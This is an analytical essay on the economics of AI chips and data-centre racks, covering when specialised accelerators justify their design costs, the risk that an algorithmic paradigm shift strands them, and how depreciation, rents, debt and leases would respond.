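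How much the selection effect matters for a forecast depends on where the next algorithm comes from. If researchers find it as usual, by trying ideas on GPUs and keeping the ones that work, it will have passed the same filter as its predecessors, and 91% would be the right figure to use in the example above. 30% would be a better guide if the algorithm came from somewhere without that filter, such as mathematics, brain research or small experiments on CPUs.

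## When does it pay to build a more specialised chip?

How well a new algorithm runs will also depend on how specialised the installed chips are when it arrives, which is mostly a commercial decision. A more specialised chip has a one-time design cost for its maker and saves money for as long as people use it. The saving grows with the number of chips but stops if the chips' workload changes.

### General and specialised chips at the same price

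*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) models the choice between a general processor, such as a CPU, and a chip specialised for one kind of work. The specialised chip costs more because fewer customers share its design cost. For the same money, a buyer could get several general chips in succession, each faster than the last. The specialised chip is the better purchase if it does more work than they would over the same period.

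Let *T* be the number of years for which that money would keep the buyer supplied with general chips, and let *λ* be the yearly improvement in general chips. The specialised chip breaks even when:

speedup = ((1 + *λ*)<sup>*T*</sup> − 1) / (*T* × ln(1 + *λ*))

The speedup is the specialised chip's speed divided by the first general chip's speed. The right-hand side is the average speed of the general chips over the whole period, on the same scale.

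*T* depends on prices:

*T* = (*m*/2) × (1 + *F*/(*κN*))

Here *m* is how many years the buyer keeps each general chip, *F* is the fixed cost of the specialised chip (mainly its design), *κ* is the cost of manufacturing one chip of either kind, and *N* is the number of specialised chips sold. The 2 appears because Thompson and Spanuth assumed that a general chip's share of fixed costs equals its manufacturing cost.

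They assume that a chip is used for four years (*m*), and that a specialised chip costs $50 to make (*κ*) plus a share of $30 million in fixed costs (*F*). If the maker sells 83,000 specialised chips, each must cover $361 of the fixed costs, which brings its price to $411. A general chip costs $100, so the buyer could get 4.1 of them for the same money, enough for 16.5 years. General chips improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004. At that rate, they would be over 600 times as fast after 16.5 years and about 98 times as fast on average over the period, so the specialised chip would need roughly a hundredfold speedup to be worth buying. From 2008 to 2013 general chips improved by only 8% a year. At that rate, they would be about twice as fast on average, so a twofold speedup would be enough.

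| Speedup from specialising | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The 16.5 years are a weakness of the model, because few buyers would keep a chip that long. A specialised chip discarded after five years would need to be more than six times as fast to do as much work for the money, even at the slower rate of improvement.

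Buyers also have to rewrite their software. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost at $11 per line of code, which comes to about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines and $500 million for one the size of Microsoft Office. This cost is added to *F* in the formula, and the number of chips needed rises in proportion to *F*. Rewriting the small program would raise that number from 83,000 to 86,000, and rewriting the large one would raise it to about 1.5 million. The cost also discourages buyers who have rewritten their code for a specialised chip from switching back.

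Google's first TPU shows how demand can justify a new chip. In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, Dean (2019) recalls a rough calculation that running Google's improved speech recognition on CPUs would mean doubling the number of computers in its data centres. According to Thompson and Spanuth, experts put the fixed cost of Google's chip at tens of millions of dollars, far less than the cost of doubling those computers.

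### Today's design costs

Designing a chip now costs much more than the $30 million to $80 million that *The Hardware Lottery* gave in 2020. That range came from The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*, a summary of Thompson and Spanuth's work. By April 2026, industry sources put the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026). In August, Reuters reported a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for a single generation.

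The consultancy IBS gives a higher estimate, $725 million to design a large 2-nanometre chip. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that $314 million of this is for software and $154 million for verification (checking the design for errors). TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* points out that the estimate assumes a company with no earlier designs to reuse. Semiconductor Engineering's *What will that chip cost* doubts IBS's figures in general. It argues that if a 5-nanometre chip cost $542 million to design, as IBS estimated in 2018, only two or three such chips would be in production.

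Even half a billion dollars is little compared with what the largest buyers spend. By the end of 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on more than a million Amazon Trainium2 chips, and in early 2026 it ordered $21 billion of TPUs, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴* (2026).

Suppose a company needs a million chips, and each costs $20,000 over a five-year life, including electricity and upkeep. The total is $20 billion, and a new design pays for itself if it saves:

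design cost / (number of chips × lifetime cost of each) = $500 million / $20 billion = 2.5%

With IBS's $725 million, the figure is 3.6%. A company that needed only 30,000 chips would spend $600 million on them, and a $500 million design would have to save 83% of that to pay for itself. The biggest buyers can therefore justify specialising for gains too small to cover a smaller buyer's design costs. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic has contracts for $800 billion of TPUs and GPUs. One per cent of that would pay for 16 designs at $500 million each.

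Thompson and Spanuth's formula requires a larger gain because it assumes that the buyer of general chips can upgrade continuously. Suppose a million specialised chips cost $5,000 each to manufacture and $500 million to design, and the general chips are GPUs. The specialised chip has to be 1.2 times as fast as the first GPU if GPUs improve by 20% a year, and 1.7 times as fast if they improve by 58% a year. Etched, a start-up that designs AI chips, estimated 2.5-fold growth every two years, which is equivalent to 58% a year. It attributed that growth mainly to larger GPUs, so speed per dollar has probably grown more slowly.

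A saving of a few per cent justifies building a specialised chip only if the saving is measured against the GPUs on sale when the chip is ready. A design that is 5% better than today's GPU will probably be worse than the GPU of two years from now. Large companies can deal with this by designing a new specialised chip for each generation, but they have to pay the design cost each time.

### The risk of a paradigm shift

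All these sums assume that the work stays the same. Suppose instead that each year there is a probability *h* of a paradigm shift that makes the chip useless. The chance that it is still useful after *t* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>. Dean wrote that a chip often takes 18 to 24 months to reach a data centre, so the savings start in about the third year. If the chip then saves *S* dollars a year for five years, the expected saving is:

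*S* × ((1 − *h*)<sup>3</sup> + (1 − *h*)<sup>4</sup> + (1 − *h*)<sup>5</sup> + (1 − *h*)<sup>6</sup> + (1 − *h*)<sup>7</sup>)

For the company with a million chips, a 5% saving is worth $200 million a year, or $1 billion in total if no shift comes, compared with a design cost of $500 million.

| Yearly chance of a shift | Chance of lasting all seven years | Expected value of a 5% saving | Saving needed to break even |
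|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $1,000 million | 2.5% |
| 5% | 70% | $776 million | 3.2% |
| 10% | 48% | $597 million | 4.2% |
| 20% | 21% | $344 million | 7.3% |
| 30% | 8% | $190 million | 13.1% |

Chip designers have a simpler rule. Dean wrote that AI chips typically need a useful life of at least three years to be economically viable, and Hooker repeats this as a condition for new hardware in general. The example is roughly consistent with this, since saving $200 million a year repays the $500 million design cost in two and a half years. But the payback time depends on the size of the saving, and a chip that saved 20% would repay its design cost in under eight months.

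The rule is also harder to meet than it sounds, because the work has to stay stable while the chip is being designed as well. Dean concluded that designers must predict what machine learning will look like two to five years ahead. If the chance of a shift is 10% each year, the chance of five years without one is 59%, and at 20% a year it falls to 33%.

We can only estimate *h* roughly, from history. If an event has not happened in *n* years, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance of happening in the next year at 1 in *n* + 2. Matrix multiplication has dominated AI for about 14 years, since neural networks overtook other methods in 2012, which gives 1 in 16, or 6%. Leading language models have been transformers for at least seven years, since GPT-2 in 2019, which gives 1 in 9, or 11%. That is probably too low for a chip that can run only transformers, since companies already use models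 that mix attention with Mamba-2 layers, and a smaller change is enough to make a more specialised chip obsolete. Both estimates could also be too low if AI systems speed up the search for new methods.

A company that buys specialised chips risks more than the design cost, because it also gives up the chance to use flexible chips for the new method. Suppose the shift comes halfway through the chips' five-year life and makes the specialised chips worthless, while GPUs would keep half of their remaining value, or $5 billion. A specialised chip that saves 5% is then a bad choice if the chance of such a shift is above about 9%, or less than 2% a year. But if the chip saves 90%, the company comes out ahead even if the shift is certain, because it has already saved $9 billion by then. On these assumptions, small savings justify only chips that keep most of their flexibility, and a chip that gives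 up nearly all of it has to be several times cheaper to use.

### How much flexibility each kind of chip gives up

**Nvidia GPUs** give up the most efficiency in exchange for flexibility. Etched estimated that only about 3% of the transistors on an H100 perform matrix multiplication. This figure exaggerates how much efficiency is lost to flexibility, since any AI chip needs many transistors for memory, communication and control. Peake notes that each generation of GPUs has added new circuits for AI without changing the way people program the chip. GPUs would remain useful after almost any change of algorithm that left plenty of parallel work, although their matrix units might be idle.

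**Google's TPUs** give up some of that range to gain efficiency. Dean describes the aim as hardware for dense, low-precision matrix arithmetic "and not much else", which programmers can still use for many different models. The first TPU could run programs that made up about 95% of Google's demand for running neural networks. Google designed it before the transformer existed, and now trains its Gemini models on later generations of the chip. The general design therefore survived one large change in AI, although Google has redesigned the chip several times.

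Google has now specialised further, with one chip for training and another for running models. Huxiu's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026) compares the two:

- The TPU 8t, for training, works in groups of up to 9,600 chips. It has separate circuits for looking up scattered entries in large tables, which Google mainly needs for search, advertising and recommendations.
- The TPU 8i, for running models, has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, so more of each conversation's KV cache can stay on the chip.

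Both chips would suit a new kind of model that still consisted of large matrix products. The 8t's lookup circuits might also help with a sparse method. But an algorithm that kept learning while serving users would need the strengths of both chips at once, so dividing the work between them would make less sense.

**Amazon's Trainium** is about as specialised as a TPU and would remain useful after much the same changes in algorithms. Its advantage is that a large customer can influence the design. Huxiu reports that Anthropic has worked closely on optimising Trainium, although Amazon owns the designs and decides what to manufacture. Its disadvantage is software. Etched claimed in 2024 that Amazon, AMD, Intel and others had together spent billions on software for their chips with little success. But Etched was a competitor, and Claude's use of a million Trainium2 chips suggests that a determined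 customer can overcome the problem, though a small research group with an unusual algorithm would find it harder.

**Transformer-only chips** were Etched's original plan. In 2024 it announced Sohu, a chip that could run transformers but not most other kinds of neural network, including earlier image networks and LSTMs. Leaving out flexible control circuits made room for more arithmetic. Etched said that a server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100s, and that the chips would run at over 90% of their maximum arithmetic speed, compared with about 30% for a GPU. Sohu could have handled larger transformers and small changes to their layers. Etched wrote that "our chips will be useless" if a new design replaced transformers.

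Etched has since given up that restriction. StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $300M at a $10.3 Billion Valuation*, a press release from July 2026, describes the hardware as "architecture-agnostic" and reports that it runs Mamba. The investment firm Kleiner Perkins writes that Etched expanded its original bet on transformers to AI models more broadly as the market evolved. Etched's *Frontier inference clusters* now attributes the company's advantage to other features, such as arithmetic circuits that work at less than half the usual voltage, which let the chip do more calculations without overheating. The trading firm Jane Street received the first rack in July, according to StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* (2026). By then, the company that had made the most explicit bet on one type of model had widened its plans.

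**Taalas chips** have a single model wired into their circuits, so they don't have to fetch the numbers that make up the model from separate memory. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the first chip, HC1, ran Llama 3.1 8B at nearly 17,000 tokens a second. Taalas says this was 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, at a tenth of the power.

A finished Taalas chip can never run another model. According to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), users can still change how much text its model takes in at once and retrain it lightly with low-rank adapters, small grids of numbers that modify the model's output. HC1 was already out of date when Taalas presented it, because Meta had released Llama 3.1 about 19 months earlier, in July 2024, and eight billion parameters was small even then. The next chip, HC2,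 is for models with about 20 billion parameters. At that size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 50 chips.

Taalas deals with the risk of change by making each new version of its chip cheap. Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next, so the versions share most of the design cost. Taalas says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months. If so, a chip might pay for itself in much less than Dean's three years, provided customers wanted to keep the same model for that long. A new kind of algorithm would be a bigger problem, since engineers might have to redesign the shared layers too.

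AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. It plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs in complete systems (AMD, 2026). In such a system, Taalas's fixed chips could serve a popular model while the GPUs ran everything else, so a change of algorithm would make only part of the hardware obsolete.

| Chip | Changes it would survive | Changes it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | Almost any method with plenty of parallel work | A long chain of dependent steps |
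| Google TPU, Amazon Trainium | New models made of large matrix products | Methods with little matrix multiplication |
| Transformer-only chip | Larger or slightly altered transformers | Any other type of model |
| Taalas chip | Light retraining, a different length of text | Any new model |

### Would demand keep specialised chips alive?

Etched's 2024 statement also explains how specialised chips could stay in use after a better algorithm arrives. Customers who want to run transformers pay for chips that run them cheaply. A rival algorithm has to start on GPUs and compete with transformers running on specialised chips. If a specialised chip ran a transformer at a tenth of the GPU cost, a new algorithm that did the same job with a fifth of the calculations would still cost twice as much, because it would be running on GPUs. Most customers would stay with transformers, and their money would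 pay for the next transformer chip.

Demand is certainly large enough to pay for such chips. TechInsights' *Chip Observer* (2026) puts spending on AI infrastructure by Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $650 billion for 2026. Some of the demand is committed years ahead. Huxiu reports that Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing power over ten years. A company with contracts like these can be fairly confident that it will need chips for several years, but it can't be as confident that they will run the same algorithm.

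Only part of these totals is demand for one fixed kind of work. According to Downing, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and by one estimate less than a third of that went on serving customers. Most of the rest was for research and development, where methods change fastest. Researchers also run existing models a lot, so a chip that can't train models could do some of this work. But a company that uses its chips mainly for research has a strong reason to keep them flexible.

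Etched's argument also assumes that the old and new methods can do the same jobs. If a new algorithm could do valuable work that no transformer could, its users would pay for GPUs even if transformers were ten times cheaper to run. Transformer chips could still sell well for routine tasks, so both kinds of hardware might remain in production. By Thompson and Spanuth's figures, specialised chips can survive with only enough customers to cover the cost of the next design.

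Hooker replies that spending on today's methods leaves little money for the hardware that other methods would need. Neural networks have so many commercial uses that investment in chips for them is assured, while neuromorphic, optical and analogue chips have few immediate customers. Hooker argues that such projects need sustained private and public funding, because hardware based on new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop. DARPA's Electronics Resurgence Initiative, the US programme that Hooker mentions, committed $1.5 billion in 2018, which is less than the four companies on TechInsights' list now spend on AI infrastructure every day.

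Thompson and Spanuth describe a related effect on general chips. When customers with large budgets move to specialised chips, they stop helping to fund the development of general ones. General chips then improve more slowly, which gives other customers a reason to leave. Areas of computing with enough money end up in a "fast lane", and the rest are left with hardware that hardly improves. An algorithm that needed excellent CPUs could be held back by slow hardware progress for years before anyone recognised its value.

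The new AI chip companies provide some evidence for Hooker's view. Investors gave Etched $700 million in a single round in August 2026, and Taalas had raised about $219 million before AMD agreed to buy it. Their chips differ substantially from GPUs but are meant to run the kinds of model that people already use. The investment has made chips more varied but has done little for methods that have no customers yet.

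Nvidia's market share suggests that the move towards more specialised chips is still limited. Huxiu puts Nvidia's share of the market for chips that run models at 74%, and reports that it has grown. Some of those chips may be the more specialised ones Nvidia now sells, but flexible GPUs remain its main product.

Cheaper design could make more alternative chips worth building. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* argues that AI agents are sharply reducing the cost of starting a chip design. In Thompson and Spanuth's formula, if the fixed cost falls to a tenth, so does the number of chips needed to cover it. A twofold speedup would then justify a specialised chip with a market of about 8,000 chips, so even a little-known algorithm might get its own hardware. Its developers would still have to compete with Nvidia, Google and Amazon for factory capacity.

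## What would dedicated AI racks be worth after a change of algorithm?

After a change of algorithm, most of the AI racks that companies had already paid for would probably keep running for years, even if their computing time sold for much less, because running a rack costs far less than buying one. Their owners could still lose a lot of money.

### What a rack costs, and which parts would outlast the chips

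Estimates of the price of Nvidia's GB300 rack differ widely. Morgan Stanley puts it at about $4 million, according to Tom's Hardware. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* describes purchase orders from August 2026 that point to about $5 million, plus several hundred thousand dollars to connect the rack to a network. A source told Tom's Hardware that the price is $6 million to $6.5 million and that many quoted prices don't include a proper warranty.

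Morgan Stanley gives more detail on the newer Vera Rubin rack, which it expects to cost large cloud companies $7.8 million. The amounts below are based on its prices of $55,000 per GPU and $5,000 per CPU and its estimate that memory makes up a quarter of the rack's total cost. This assumes that the quarter excludes the memory inside the GPUs, which the GPU price already covers.

| Part of a Vera Rubin rack | Cost | Use with a different kind of chip |
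|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs with their own memory | $4.0 million | None |
| 36 CPUs | $0.2 million | They run any software, but on boards designed for these GPUs |
| Other memory and storage | $1.9 million | Good for storage drives, limited for memory |
| Switches, boards, power supplies, cooling, frame | $1.7 million | Little, apart from power supplies and the frame |

The GPUs' memory is useless without them, and the switches inside the rack work only with chips that use Nvidia's links. But servers of any kind can use the standard cables and switches in the network outside the rack.

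The building would keep most of its value. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a typical data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else, including land, construction, and electrical and cooling equipment. A GB300 rack draws about 140 kilowatts, so its share of that $14 billion is about $2 million. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein puts the cost of an older GB200 rack at $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. By these figures, 32% to 42% of the money goes on things that a different kind of computer could use.

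Some of that would need rebuilding. The cooling parts inside a GB300 rack cost only about $50,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack*, but the pipes and chillers outside it have to match the heat it gives off. A hall laid out for 140-kilowatt racks would need new wiring and plumbing to take the 600-kilowatt Rubin Ultra racks, while machines that draw less power would be easier to fit.

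Electricity is a small part of a data centre's yearly cost. In another model, Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, including the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. The model's assumptions about power use and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour imply that electricity costs about $590 million, or 7% of the total.

### When is it worth switching off an old rack?

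Switching a rack off doesn't recover its purchase price, so it is worth running as long as its output sells for more than its electricity and upkeep cost. A rack that still works but no longer meets this condition is stranded hardware.

A new platform has to clear a higher bar, because nobody has paid for it yet. Its price must cover the purchase of the machine as well as the running costs. When there is room for both machines, the new platform drives out the old rack only if:

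full cost of the new platform per unit of work < running cost of the old rack per unit of work

Suppose a GB300 rack costs $4 million and lasts five years. It draws 140 kilowatts, and cooling and other losses raise this to 182, using Epoch AI's typical ratio of 1.3 between a site's total power and that of its computers. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the sums are:

purchase price per year = $4,000,000 / 5 = $800,000

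electricity per year = 182 × 8,760 hours × $0.08 = $127,500

full cost per year = $927,500

$927,500 / $127,500 = 7.3

Owners would therefore replace a working rack only if the new platform could do the same work for less than about a seventh of the old rack's total cost to them. If it could do the work for a fifth of that cost, buyers would choose it for every new order, but owners would keep running their old racks.

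The factor depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Yearly running cost | How many times cheaper the new platform must be |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $127,500 | 7.3 |
| Rack price of $6.5 million | $127,500 | 11.2 |
| Upkeep of $100,000 a year | $227,500 | 4.5 |
| Electricity at $0.16 | $255,100 | 4.1 |

After a paradigm shift, the unit of work has to be something customers want, such as a finished piece of code, because the new platform might be unable to run a transformer and might need far fewer calculations for the same result. If the new chip did each calculation at half the cost and the new algorithm needed a quarter as many, the result would cost an eighth as much, which is enough to pass the test in the first row.

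Old racks can keep their value after a better machine appears if the new machine is scarce. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin generates text at a tenth of Blackwell's cost per token, which would already put Blackwell racks close to retirement if it held for all work. But the rent of a Blackwell B200 GPU rose by 4.7% to $9.52 an hour in the week to 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Although Nvidia's figure probably describes a favourable task, the main reason Blackwell still rents for so much is likely to be supply. Until factories make enough new machines to meet demand, customers who can't get one will pay well for an old one.

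### Where power is scarce

If a data centre has no spare power or floor space, an old rack also has to earn more than a new machine would in its place. Suppose the new machine costs $4 million, draws the same power and does *k* times as much work. Replacing the old rack then pays when the extra income exceeds the $800,000 a year that the new machine costs to own:

(*k* − 1) × yearly income of the old rack > $800,000

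| Yearly income of the old rack | Work the new machine must do, compared with the old |
|---|---|
| $127,500 | 7.3 times |
| $400,000 | 3 times |
| $800,000 | 2 times |
| $1,600,000 | 1.5 times |

The first row matches the earlier result, since at that income the old rack barely covers its electricity. At higher prices a much smaller improvement is enough. Strong demand therefore keeps old racks in use longer where there is room for more machines, and leads to their being replaced sooner where there isn't.

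Power is now scarce in many places. At the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, builders took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a powered, cooled and connected hall as the scarce asset, which keeps its value whatever hardware it holds. It also observes that owners rarely move or dismantle an installed rack. When a customer's contract ends, the owner offers the same rack to someone else, because earning anything above the running cost is better than leaving it idle.

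*AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, predicted that once Blackwell chips were plentiful, running the older H100 where power was limited would be "untenable at any rental price". The reasoning matches the second test, but the prediction has not come true so far. H100 rents rose in 2026, partly because Blackwell chips never became plentiful enough.

### How long do AI chips stay useful?

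Companies' published accounts reflect an estimate of how long their machines will stay in use. They spread a machine's cost over those years and call each year's share depreciation. For a $4 million rack, that share is $667,000 with a six-year life and $1.33 million with a three-year life. Assuming a longer life raises this year's reported profit, even if the machine is the same.

Large cloud companies used to assume that servers lasted three or four years. They later moved to five or six, as Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, recounts. Then they diverged:

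- **Amazon** cut the life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five in January 2025, because of the faster pace of AI development. Hudson Labs puts the effect at $1.4 billion of extra depreciation that year. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early.
- **Meta** went the other way and extended most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion. It has since extended some servers that don't run AI to seven years, according to CTech.

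In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, accused the industry of hiding costs. He argued that AI chips last only two or three years, and that large companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia, whose customers' accounts were in question, answered its critics in a seven-page memo to stock analysts, according to The American Bazaar.

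Some replies were about accounting rules. Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, explains that a useful life is each company's own estimate of how long it will use a machine, so revising it is not an admission of fraud. Usvyatsky nevertheless expected companies with six-year lives to follow Amazon, since many had set those lives when their data centres were full of CPUs. Cooper was also unpersuaded by the accusation of misreporting. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should subtract the expected sale price from their cost before calculating depreciation, so a shorter life has less effect than it seems to.

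Other replies concerned the chips themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) argues that GPUs last much longer than the critics think, as CPUs did before them. The best physical evidence is in Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026). A research computing centre that ran 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days replaced six cards, or 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. The 9% failure rate that commentators often quote from Meta's training of Llama 3 is based on interruptions to the job, and most memory errors need only a restart.

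Zeoli also lists retirement dates for older cloud GPUs. Cloud companies retired the K80 after about seven years, Microsoft withdrew the V100 after eight, and Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026 after nine, in each case for reasons other than chip failure.

Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "obsolete". Brightman, a critic whose argument Fortune (2026) reported in April, counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, its running costs and a return for investors. By that standard, the rack in the example is obsolete once it earns less than $927,500 a year plus the investors' return. By the retirement test, it is obsolete only once it earns less than $127,500 a year. Between those two amounts, the rack is a bad investment but still worth running, so Burry could be right about the investment even if the rack runs for eight years. Only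 the retirement test matters for a hardware overhang, because it determines which chips are still in working order when new software arrives.

### What do rents and resale prices show?

H100 rents rose in 2026, contrary to what critics had argued. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that a one-year contract for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Short-term rents rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, as companies that couldn't get newer chips settled for the H100, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). These prices are rough. In mid-October, transactions averaged $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

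Rents rose even for the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a study by the computing-price publisher Ornn, reports that the chip's short-term rent rose by 20% between March and September 2026. The share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%. Ornn's analysts estimate the price of a five-year A100 contract at 80% of the monthly rate, although the chip would be over 11 years old by the end. Nobody is obliged to trade at that estimate.

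Ornn also found that the A100 ran one model more cheaply than its successor, the H100. On gpt-oss-120b, an open model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, a fully used A100 produced a million tokens for $0.12 and an H100 for $0.27. The two measurements used different software set-ups, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The A100's low rent probably outweighs its lower speed on such a model.

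Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, compares Ornn's GPU rental prices with a steady six-year decline. In October every GPU rented for between 9% and 143% more than that decline would predict. But the A100 and H100 had spent more of their lives below the predicted price than above it, and prices began to surge only in April. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* attributes much of the surge to new uses, and argues that rents for old GPUs would be a lot lower without coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

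Resale prices are a weaker guide because few used chips change hands. According to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, prices for used H100s reached $50,000 at the height of the 2024 shortage and then fell sharply. Barkr's index, which follows the same GPU models over time, rose from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its original value after four years.

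All this evidence shows how chips age while the algorithms they run stay similar. The A100, H100 and B200 run the same kinds of model with the same matrix arithmetic, so when a new chip is scarce, an old one is a slower substitute. The data include no period in which a new algorithm ran badly on old chips. The closest case is the K80, which went on sale before the transformer existed and was still for rent when transformers had taken over language processing. But earlier networks also relied on matrix multiplication, so that change was much smaller than the one in question here.

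The data show that demand can affect a chip's value more than age does, and a paradigm shift would change demand. A100s kept their value in 2026 because people found more work for them. If customers moved to a system that the A100 couldn't run, its low failure rate would not preserve its value.

### What could old racks do after a shift?

The racks would be most valuable for serving existing models. Companies have built products around these models, and many would not change a working product in the first year. Ornn notes that long-running agents, batches of tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) can tolerate delays, so their users can choose the cheapest hardware. Systems that rank advertisements or recommend products would still need accelerators.

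Old racks could also help develop the new system by running existing models, which can write training examples, grade answers and set practice problems. They could do this even if the new algorithm ran on different chips. Demand for this work might be large at first, but it would shrink if the new system became better at producing its own training material.

The racks could also run simulation programs, at least those that consist mainly of matrix products. Scientific computing is a much smaller market than AI, though, and could probably use only a small share of the racks.

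These uses would earn owners less than today's rents suggest, because many owners would turn to them at the same time. Princeton CITP notes that a used chip is worth little to a buyer who lacks the power, cooling, network and skill to run it. Most potential buyers are therefore the same companies that would be trying to sell. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes what a chip earns for its owner from what a buyer would pay for it, which can be far less for specialised equipment.

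To estimate how far rents might fall, suppose a third of all accelerators serve customers and the rest do research, roughly how Anthropic divided its computing budget in early 2026. After a change of algorithm, research moves to other hardware, which leaves three times as many accelerators available to serve the old models. A B300, the GPU in the GB300 rack, rented for $10.85 an hour in late November 2026. The table shows the new rent under two assumptions about how customers respond to lower prices.

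| Demand for old models at any given price | Rent if halving the price doubles use | Rent if halving the price raises use by 41% |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $3.62 | $1.21 |
| Halved | $1.81 | $0.30 |
| Cut to a quarter | $0.90 | $0.08 |

In the earlier example, the rack's electricity costs $0.20 per GPU-hour and its full cost is $1.47. At a rent of $3.62 or $1.81, its owner would still make a profit over five years, before building and finance costs. At $1.21, $0.90 or $0.30, the owner would lose money on the purchase but should keep the rack running, because the rent would still cover the electricity. Owners would switch off racks only in the $0.08 case, where about two-fifths would shut down and the rent would settle near $0.20. Upkeep of $100,000 a year would raise the shut-down point to $0.36, so owners would switch off some racks in the $0.30 case too. They would switch off the oldest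 chips first, because those do the least work per kilowatt-hour.

These calculations leave out competition for power. If machines for the new algorithm needed the same halls, owners would remove old racks as fast as replacements arrived. At a rent of $0.90, a fully used rack earns about $570,000 a year. By the second test, replacing it would be justified if a new machine earned 2.4 times as much.

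### Debt and leases

The retirement test leaves out money already spent, but a company that borrowed the money still has to repay it. Suppose the owner of the $4 million rack borrowed $3 million at 10% interest over five years, with payments of about $791,000 a year. If a change of algorithm cut the rack's income to $500,000 a year, the owner would have $372,500 left after electricity, less than half of the annual payment. The owner might go bankrupt, but the rack would probably keep running, since a lender or new owner would also prefer $372,500 a year to nothing.

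Debt therefore mostly affects who owns the racks and how fast their price falls. A company with savings can wait for a better market, but one that has missed its payments may have to accept any offer, and its sales push down the price of everyone else's racks. According to Cape Fear Advisors, credit agreements at the cloud companies CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale bar the ordinary sale of GPU servers. The lenders rely mainly on the income from customers' contracts. The bar on sales may prevent a rush to sell while those contracts last, but it also stops the borrowers from selling early.

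That income can depend on very few customers. Microsoft, which CoreWeave also lists as a competitor, provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. CoreWeave's largest customer accounted for 40% in the first half of 2026. A customer that can build its own data centres has little reason to renew a contract for chips that don't suit the new algorithm, so a change of algorithm could end the income from the racks at the same time as it reduced their value.

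AI computing as a whole has only a thin margin to absorb such a loss. According to Blockworks, the analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. A 16% fall in revenue would have eliminated the difference, before counting the costs of electricity and interest.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, they have to use savings or raise money from outside.

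Leases last even longer than loans. By March 2026, one large technology company had committed to about $183 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres and networks, with terms of up to 30 years. A 30-year lease spans five generations of racks that each last six years. If the next kind of AI computer needs as much power as today's, the company can put it in the same halls and the lease is an asset. But if the new algorithm trains best on a few dozen very fast chips, and serving its users takes less computing than serving users of today's models, the company will owe rent for decades on halls it can't fill.

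## How fast could firms with large cash reserves change their hardware?

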